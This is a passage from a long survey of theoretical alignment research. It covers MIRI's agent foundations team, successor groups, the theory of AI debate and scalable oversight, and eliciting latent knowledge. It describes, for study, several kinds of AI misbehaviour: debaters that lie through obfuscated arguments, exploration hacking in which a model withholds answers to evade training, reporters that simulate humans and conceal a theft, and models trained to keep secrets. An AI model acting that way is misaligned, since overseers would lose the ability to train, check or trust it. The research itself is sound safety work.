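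Theorems in this agenda typically bound regret, the gap between what a learner achieves and what it could have achieved if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. Alexander Appel and Kosoy prove such bounds in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. A regret bound is useful for alignment only if the reward is something people want the agent to pursue, so the agenda also needs its definition of alignment between agents.

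### How MIRI gave up its team

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for a shorter time than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organization in 2000 to speed up smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later rejected that assumption, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. According to a MIRI strategy update, the organization concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020. Nate Soares, a MIRI leader, wrote in December 2020 that the engineering-heavy program had "largely failed". MIRI kept the agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022 and did not try to expand it.

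In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. They were also encouraged by how seriously policymakers and the public took the risk of extinction. They sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart disagreed from within MIRI, arguing that research was still its greater strength and that its experience in agent foundations could support safety standards.

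MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". This argument from low tractability depends on how soon artificial general intelligence is expected. In a fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was nine years away. Someone who expected it in 40 years could accept everything else MIRI believed about the research and still want to fund it.

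Lack of money doesn't explain MIRI's decision to stop supporting its agent foundations team. MIRI (2024) reported spending $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and it had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019. Its leaders also considered and rejected keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella that raised its own restricted funds. When a reader asked what a pause in AI development was for, if not this kind of research, MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though Bensinger considered its existence net-positive. Another employee, commenting on the MIRI (2025) fundraiser, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

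Later events fit the other two explanations better. The departing researchers were experienced and suddenly available, but they had no obvious leader or ready money. A commenter who was helping them find a legal sponsor reported that they had not settled on a leadership structure or a shared agenda. This commenter expected an umbrella organization for individual researchers in the short term, and another commenter thought that would suit the work better than a common plan. Demski had been out of a job for more than a month, had not secured a grant and was asking for donations on Patreon.

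Much of MIRI's research had been secret, and Demski thought this slowed it considerably by depriving researchers of feedback, although some at MIRI disagreed. If Demski is right, MIRI's record understates what an open group of the same size could have achieved, which makes it harder to judge the tractability of agent foundations from that record.

Two months earlier, on April 16, 2024, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers also did theoretical work, had closed after 19 years (Genetic Literacy Project, *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute*, 2024). Stuart Armstrong, a researcher there, had co-written the 2015 paper that introduced corrigibility. The institute blamed Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so the closure is little evidence about whether the research could succeed.

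### The groups that remained

Orthogonal, the European nonprofit founded in 2023, set out to do the kind of research MIRI was abandoning. Its founder, Tamsin Leake, expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment" within months to years. Orthogonal planned to write a goal in fully formal mathematics that a superintelligence could safely pursue. Its main proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), would define that goal by what a person would have answered if asked a different question at a particular moment in the past. Leake announced the organization while still looking for funding, and hoped to hire researchers and run a fellowship. McAleese found one full-time equivalent there in 2025, and the 2025 review has no entry for QACI.

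Dovetail grew more slowly and lasted. Alex Altair adopted the name during a fellowship that began in late 2024, and in early 2025 was still talking about turning it into "an actual org". It probably counts as a second new organization in agent foundations, alongside Orthogonal.

The Dovetail fellowship had a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Altair, who leads the group, received 14 applications, accepted three people and kept a fourth from an earlier project. By mid-February 2025 the fellows had done about 1,000 hours of research at $25 an hour, roughly half of one person's working year. In a report on the fellowship, Altair described some small original results but no papers, and estimated that new people need about three months to learn the field. At that rate, a nine-month starting grant leaves six months for research. Altair also acknowledged, "In 3 years of research I have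 not produced a result." But the applicants were good enough that Altair wished for more money to give them.

ARIA gave Dovetail a larger grant in 2025 to fund a group of roughly four to six people led by Altair and Alfred Harwood. The jobs paid the equivalent of £36,000 a year and initially lasted ten weeks, with some extended to a year. Dovetail was recruiting again in April 2026 with ARIA's support (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2026). The group expanded once it had more money, which is modest evidence that a lack of funders explains why so few new organizations formed.

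Kosoy's group, CORAL, is smaller. McAleese counts two FTEs there, while the 2025 review lists three for the whole learning-theoretic agenda, with funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, AISI and Coefficient Giving. Having four funders for about three people suggests that at least this agenda did not lack backers, although it doesn't show that they would have paid for 20 people.

Other support is more scattered. Iliad organizes conferences on the mathematics of alignment. Google DeepMind employs some researchers who study agents theoretically, including Marcus Hutter. He and Cole Wyeth wrote about how standard models of an ideal agent fail when the agent is part of its environment. Resolution, the nonprofit launched in June 2026, has expressed interest in agent foundations.

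### Need and relevance

The case for doing this work before superintelligence is that a failure may be irreversible by then. For example, whether a system keeps its goals when it redesigns itself matters most once it can do so without human help. Some supporters also see the research as preparation. The commenter who helped MIRI's former team wanted theory to be ready for a time when AI systems could speed up alignment research. Dovetail describes nearly all its ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that someone has to turn them into definitions before anyone can prove anything. An AI system that is good at proofs will help most with ideas that already have definitions. Researchers still have to choose definitions that capture what they care about, because a proof about the wrong definition is no use.

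Dovetail's *Our research agenda* gives a further reason: arguments that powerful AI threatens humanity are still conceptual and provide little precise guidance. A formal version would show which assumptions the conclusion needs, which could help even if it weakened the argument.

The main objection is that the theory has little to do with the AI systems companies are building. An early contributor to the field, whose result on cooperation between programs also uses Löb's theorem, commented on Richard Ngo's *What just happened* that the field was "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, so that any simple theory would need absurd assumptions, and that studying human intelligence seemed more relevant.

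Ngo replied that motion, life and computation must also have looked too messy for simple theories before Newton, Darwin and Turing. People working on a subject can't easily tell whether it is messy or just not yet understood. This is a fair answer to anyone who is sure that no theory exists, but the examples are all successes, and Ngo conceded that some fields remain messy. It also doesn't address MIRI's concern, since a theory of agents could exist and still take 50 years to find.

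A theorem that applies to trained networks would answer the objection better. *General Agents Need World Models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers one candidate. It proves that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was made, so it covers neural networks. In principle, one could recover a network's model of the world from its choices alone.

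The weak point is the set of goals, which demands more than any real system is likely to satisfy. Dovetail suggested the search for a more plausible set as a fellowship project. Santiago Cifuentes, one of its fellows, has since presented an extension at Dovetail that covers agents that act partly at random and worlds they can only partly observe. Both conditions apply to the language models that companies now use as agents.

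## The theory of scalable oversight

Training a model on human ratings works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight methods are meant for cases where they can't, such as when a model has written a 300-page contract. Experiments test whether a method helps today's judges supervise today's models, while theorists study what it would guarantee for much stronger models, and under which assumptions.

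*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges were more accurate when two advisers argued opposite sides than when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive findings come from setups that hide reference material from the judge. An adviser who has read a document the judge hasn't seen is a convenient substitute for one who reasons better than the judge, but the two may behave quite differently. The theory can deal directly with advisers who reason better, but it relies on strong assumptions.

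### The debate game

Much of the theory concerns debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed while they were at OpenAI. The game has three steps:

1. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge picks the winner, and training reinforces whatever wins.

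Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The debate never reaches other topics, such as the beaches, because it follows only one line through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both sides play well, that line leads to the point that decides the question. This depends on the assumption, which Irving and colleagues state openly, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

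"AI Safety via Debate" uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, to show which problems a judge can decide with the help of a debate. The judge stands in for a person with limited time and works in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can solve only problems in the class P. With one adviser who supplies solutions to check, the judge can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. With two debaters who play optimally, and a number of turns that can also grow polynomially, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The proof is short because one can write any PSPACE problem in the form "Alice has a move such that,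 whatever Bob replies, Alice has a move such that...", which already describes a debate.

### A claim with a million steps

Suppose Alice claims that a simulation of 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰) ends in a certain state, and the judge has time to check one step. Alice also gives the state at the midpoint. Bob chooses the half that he thinks contains an error, Alice gives the state in the middle of that half, and they repeat this until one step is left, after 20 halvings. The judge then checks that step.

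If Alice's final state is wrong, at least one half contains an error. Bob compares her midpoint with the true one and chooses the first half if hers is wrong, or the second if it is right. By repeating this, he always reaches a false step. If Alice is honest, every step is correct, so no choice leads him to an error.

The judge does not need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which Alice writes out the entire calculation and Bob points to one error. For a calculation with 2²⁰ logic gates, the judge reads at most 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate Bob points to, and three for its two inputs and its output.

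The halving method has two weaknesses. It works only for simulations without randomness, since otherwise Alice could reach a misleading result by choosing an unlikely but possible outcome at every step. It also requires Bob to know the true state at every midpoint, which the 2018 theorem makes possible by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob, with limited computing power, may know that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which step of her argument is wrong. Alice can make the argument without knowing this herself. If the argument has about a million steps and only one is false, and Bob guesses which half contains it each time the argument is split in two, he will find it in about one debate in a million.

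Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that this had happened in debates between people. Its simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number chosen to be hard to factor. A quick test proves that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none, and support this with the subclaims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't reliably tell which, because anyone who could do so would also be able to factor the number.

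The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. An honest debater may have a long argument in which every step matters, while a dishonest opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument contains a mistake, almost every step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe for defending a wrong answer. The debater picks a subclaim that would support it and has about a 50% chance of being true, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the recipe worked on every physics question they were studying.

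They concluded that debate between limited debaters can establish essentially only what the honest debater has enough computing power to verify. This covers far less than PSPACE. This limit may also exclude much of what experts know, since an expert can be justifiably 90% confident from long experience and still have no argument of reasonable length that a layperson could check.

### Writing out the whole argument

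*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by giving up the halving. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it. Bob no longer has to guess, because he can go through the argument line by line.

Their theorem covers any question that a person could settle by checking a written argument of T steps. The honest debater needs a little more than T steps of computation (on the order of T log T), and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

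Human judgments vary, so a further theorem treats each one as random. The theorem requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to these judgments. If the probabilities of all the judgments shift by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion must shift by less than Kδ, for some fixed K. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that rate. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² and still doesn't depend on T, but with the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples of human judgment even when K is 1.

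*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI system may become impossibly long when broken into steps a person can judge, even though the system could easily write out a million steps. The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the judges are wrong about some of the questions, or when every argument a person could check is too long to write down.

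### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate returns to breaking claims into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave it these rules:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. Bob gives a joint estimate for all of them, so he can be sure that one of ten is false without knowing which.
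3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that subclaim, and so on.
4. In each round Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she named, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. At the bottom, human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She can expect to gain points only if she knows more than Bob about which subclaim is false.

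The theorem has one part for a dishonest Alice and another for an honest one. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power whose estimates, on average over the questions, she can't distinguish from the truth, so she has little to gain from lying. But the computation Bob needs grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten.

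An honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim that could come up and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so the claim that most studies favor the drug has ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all q of its steps to be true, ρ = q.

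The difference between what honesty and lying earn shrinks with each level, and it takes roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal from an argument d levels deep. Two arguments of about the same size can therefore differ enormously in cost:

| How each level supports the one above | Elementary claims | ρ | Levels | ρᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves, both of which must be correct | 1,048,576 | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
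| A majority of 99 claims, with two-thirds in favor | 970,299 | about 4 | 3 | about 64 |

The first row includes the million-step simulation, so prover-estimator debate saves no computation there. The method is impractical for the second row because 99 subclaims would make Bob's computation astronomically large.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol that can handle the second row. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive and wins, or draws one of her subclaims at random with carefully chosen odds. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies favor the drug, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favorable are not, so Bob will draw one of them at least one time in four. Over three levels, his chance of reaching a false elementary claim is about 1 in 64, and 300 debates would expose the lie with about 99%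 probability. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

### The arguments that remain out of reach

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it learns about human judgment only by asking people questions. To go further, theorists would have to assume something about how people judge.

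Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reached a similar limit with a different approach. They objected that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and designed protocols that use only one model. Some of these protocols work only if a small fraction of wrong human answers would not change the result, and the rest require human judgment, or whatever else the model consults, to have a special algebraic structure. A long argument that fails if any one human judgment is wrong therefore still takes a lot of work to check with either kind of protocol. Mathematical proofs are a partial exception because software can check them.

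Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In Barnes's view, the problem had always been to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, since a judge can be safe by ignoring both. Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments, including true ones. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment.

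How much this matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but left open how often people can find such evidence. Barnes's counterexample was a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. It may translate a sentence correctly without having a compact, stable argument for the translation.

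The published theorem was also wrong for about a year. The original definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, which didn't support the proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. The corrected proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and it constructs him using the true answers, which nobody would have during training.

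### What an asymptotic guarantee leaves out

An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low once quantities such as training time and data are large enough, though it need not specify how large. According to Resolution, such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks and instead aims for theorems that assume training behaves in certain ways.

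One such assumption is that the model explores, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model tries. In exploration hacking, a debater withholds its best answer so that training can't reward it. As long as the model keeps withholding that answer, more training won't lead it to adopt the strategy that would earn the most reward, even if the theorem is correct about which strategy that is. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from UK AISI, requires separate evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. UK AISI lists finding a debate protocol that prevents exploration hacking as an open problem.

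The theorems also describe equilibria, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy, and training may not reach the right one. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, get worse at exposing lies because there are none left to expose, and then lose to a debater who starts lying again. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate covers only equilibria in which Bob has adapted to Alice's current strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, but this doesn't guarantee that training will reach such an equilibrium.

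More data would not correct a mistake that all the judges share. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how even honest debaters could disclose information that they shouldn't. AISI's sketch is also limited to low-stakes settings, where people can correct the model's mistakes before they add up to a disaster.

### Why the work stayed in teams

Debate began at OpenAI, where Barnes was still a researcher when the podcast AXRP (2021) discussed the work. By 2023 Irving was at Google DeepMind, where he developed doubly-efficient debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team worked mainly on experiments, such as training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and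 Jan Leike, resigned.

Irving moved to AISI, and researchers there and at Google DeepMind produced the first version of prover-estimator debate. AISI's alignment team, which Jacob Pfau described as new in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, initially focused on debate.

Some of the people who developed debate founded organizations for other purposes. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Barnes founded METR, and Christiano founded ARC, which turned to eliciting latent knowledge. Irving continued to work on debate, but as an employee until 2026.

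Debate theorists probably stayed with their employers because there were so few of them. The main papers on debate theory had between three and six authors, and a group that size fits easily into a team or a university department and gains little from having its own managers and fundraisers. Access to company resources is probably a weaker explanation. Debate is a way to train models, and companies have the models, the engineers and the money for human judges, but this explains where the experiments took place better than where the theory did. Proving a theorem doesn't require access to a model, and several of the 2026 results came largely from universities. Li, for example, worked at the University of Texas at Austin on a Coefficient Giving grant to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

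The drawback of a team is that its employer can close it or change its priorities. Resolution's founders argue that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that urgent work pulls theorists away from long-term questions. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the fate of the Superalignment team shows that a promise of resources doesn't protect a team. Their argument for a large organization depends on using AI to automate research, which they think became feasible only after coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025, so a founder in 2023 would have had a much weaker case for hiring 40 people to work on theory.

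## Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) try to find out what an AI system leaves out by getting that information directly from the system. Debate relies on a second system to point it out instead.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates its locks, alarms and other machinery. Part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the security camera would show if the system followed a given plan. The system also learns how people would judge each video, and carries out the plan whose video looks best.

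Some plans lead to a bad outcome even though the video looks good. For example, a thief could take the diamond after covering the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the screen, so its calculations plausibly contain the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

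### Two reporters with the same score

People can label training cases reliably only when they understand what happened, for example when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would do equally well on such cases:

- The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe, and gives that as its answer.

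Suppose people label 10,000 training cases correctly. Both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss (the error that training minimizes). Then a stronger AI system takes over running the vault, and in 100 of the next 10,000 cases its plan makes the camera show a false picture.

| Cases | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training cases with correct labels | 10,000 match the label | 10,000 match the label |
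| The same cases, but with 50 wrong labels | 9,950 match the label | 10,000 match the label |
| 9,900 later cases in which the camera is accurate | 9,900 true answers | 9,900 true answers |
| 100 later cases in which the plan fools the camera | 100 true answers | 0 true answers |

Human mistakes make things worse because the simulator, unlike the translator, copies them. The simulator is still right in 99% of the later cases, but it misses every theft. The share of thefts may also rise because the system searches for plans that look good, including ones that fool the camera.

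More training cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two reporters would give the same answers on those too. Researchers need either cases where the answers differ or a way to tell the reporters apart by how they work.

ARC looked for a method that would succeed even in the worst case. One researcher would propose a way to train the reporter, and another would try to describe a plausible situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. One such counterexample was enough to reject the method. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared having little time to replace a method that stopped working as AI improved. Under this standard, a counterexample does not show that a method would fail in practice.

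### Two remedies and their counterexamples

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the cases truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

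Training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but this would help only up to a point, because training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training another to explain it. A system that predicts how proteins fold is one example. Christiano and colleagues concluded that even an ideal version of debate would leave this gap.

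Another remedy is to penalize complicated reporters. The simulator needs a complete model of how people understand the world, while the translator only needs to look up a few facts. If the simulator takes a million parameters (adjustable numbers in a network) and the translator takes 200,000, the penalty favors the translator.

The counterexample is a much larger predictor. If it represents the world as atoms and fields, the translator might need 5 million parameters to find "the diamond" among them. The simulator still needs only a million, because people are no more complicated than before, so the penalty now favors the simulator. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computation time, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they didn't find a version that worked in every counterexample.

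In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 (*ELK prize results*). One winner, Sam Marks, suggested penalizing reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, in a series of thefts, the screen might go up faster each time, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, while the translator reports ten thefts. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change inside the predictor and a large one in the world, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers abruptly.

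ARC had already considered most of the approaches people submitted, and the proposals resembled one another more than it had expected. Many people working for a few weeks therefore added fewer new ideas than a group that size might be expected to. This is modest evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show how far a full-time team could get in several years.

### Looking for truth inside language models

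Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, treated the problem as an experimental one. They searched a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a pattern that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels for training. It turns each question into a pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then trains a probe, a simple formula that converts the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true. If these probabilities are p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", the loss is:

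(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Without the one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for favoring one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions and wrong answers. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its accuracy with CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was a weak test of dishonesty, since most of the models were not misled and starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect.

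The larger problem is that properties other than truth also fit the formula. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could assign 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" if the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse if the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and express no uncertainty, so the loss is zero.

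The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, but experiments by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that it can. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews and looked for a probe that could tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This resembles the human simulator, since the probe's output tracks what someone believes rather than what is true.

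*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), from Cadenza Labs, proposed a partial fix. Before training the probe, the method sorts the activations into clusters and removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" within each one. If the "Banana" reviews form one cluster and the "Shed" reviews another, this removes much of the added word's effect. The method doesn't solve the deeper problem of distinguishing what a model represents as true from what it represents someone else as believing.

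### Quirky models and secret-keepers

Labels can specify which property a probe should find, but researchers then need to know whether the probe still works when the model gives false answers. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 versions. They trained each version to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

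In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and then used them on Bob's hard ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best probe scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two. It recovered 89% when the questions didn't also get harder. CCS recovered 54% in the hardest test, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, as its inventors had intended.

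Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unreliable answers without extracting the right ones. They recorded the models' normal activations on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. The best detectors rated Bob's hard questions as more unusual than Alice's about 95% of the time. The name "Bob" itself may account for part of this result. On three datasets where the models behaved much the same under either name, the detectors still rated Bob's questions as more unusual about 70% to 90% of the time.

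People knew the correct answers to all of these questions, so a probe that tracked what a well-informed person would say would have done as well as one that tracked the truth. The experiment is encouraging because it shows that a model can contain a usable record of the right answer while giving a wrong one, but it doesn't address the central difficulty of distinguishing these two kinds of probe.

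In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that actively conceal knowledge. They trained one model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, another to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, and a third to act on the user's gender while denying that it knew. A smaller language model served as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

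Most of the methods that Cywiński and colleagues tried helped the auditor, including some that examined activations. But the best methods were simpler and needed no access to the model's internals, such as writing the start of the model's reply ("My secret is") and letting the model continue. These may be less useful against concealment that a model has learned over long training. Telling the auditor what kind of secret to look for also made its task easier. And a person could put each secret into words, which may be impossible for knowledge that exists only in a predictor's own concepts.

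### From a reporter to an explanation

In its later work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to explain why a network behaves as it does, instead of training a reporter to translate the network's knowledge. ARC describes this approach as a combination of interpretability and formal verification (proving that a system meets a specification). A full proof about a large network is infeasible, so ARC looks for *heuristic explanations*, which support good estimates without the certainty of a proof.

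Suppose two units in a network are each active on 10% of inputs. With no other information, a reasonable estimate is that both are active at once on 1% of inputs. If the true figure is 8%, the explanation is missing something, perhaps that both units respond to the same word. Adding this fact improves the estimate. A heuristic estimate can be useful while incomplete, unlike a proof, which would have to rule out every exception.

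*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would apply such an explanation to the vault. In the training cases, the predictor outputs a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. If it outputs the same picture in a new case because of a screen, the old explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, and the system raises an alarm. Nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts or understand how the trick works. But the explanation must be detailed enough to exclude the screen and general enough to cover harmless changes, such as a new lamp in the room. Mallen and colleagues used a much cruder detector, which only measured how unusual the activations were.

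*Low-probability estimation* deals with failures too rare for testing to find. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Suppose the behavior requires three conditions inside the network, each of which holds on one input in a thousand. A million tests would show each condition about a thousand times. If the conditions are independent, multiplying their frequencies gives one in a billion. Researchers would need an explanation of the network to establish whether they are independent.

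The 2025 shallow review lists five publications on heuristic explanations, separately from those on latent knowledge. Since then, ARC has given the agenda a more precise target, the Matching Sampling Principle. It states that, for the same amount of computation, an estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs. According to a post summarized by PulseAugur, this principle has driven much of the agenda's recent development. Sampling is hard to beat at first, but its accuracy improves slowly. If a model solves half of a set of problems, 10,000 random trials typically measure that rate to within about half a percentage point, and making the error ten times smaller takes a million trials.

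This target is still far away for large models. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated math problems of a certain kind, but he cannot predict the rate by analyzing how the model works. He thinks ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely and which mathematicians and physicists tend to assume. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding an explanation doesn't take much more effort than finding the phenomenon.

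One objection is that an automated search could not distinguish regularities that need their own explanation from those that follow from something more general. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* includes a reply based on how networks learn. A network may not have room to store separately that apples fall and that pears fall, and nobody specifies when it should replace such facts with a theory, yet training finds a workable compromise. The comparison makes the search seem less hopeless, but training succeeds because good prediction can be clearly measured, and ARC still needs an equally usable measure of good explanation.

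Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He estimated that its work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. In 2021 ARC had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward either a solution or a clear understanding of why ELK was hard, and it arguably achieved the second.

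### One parent, two organizations

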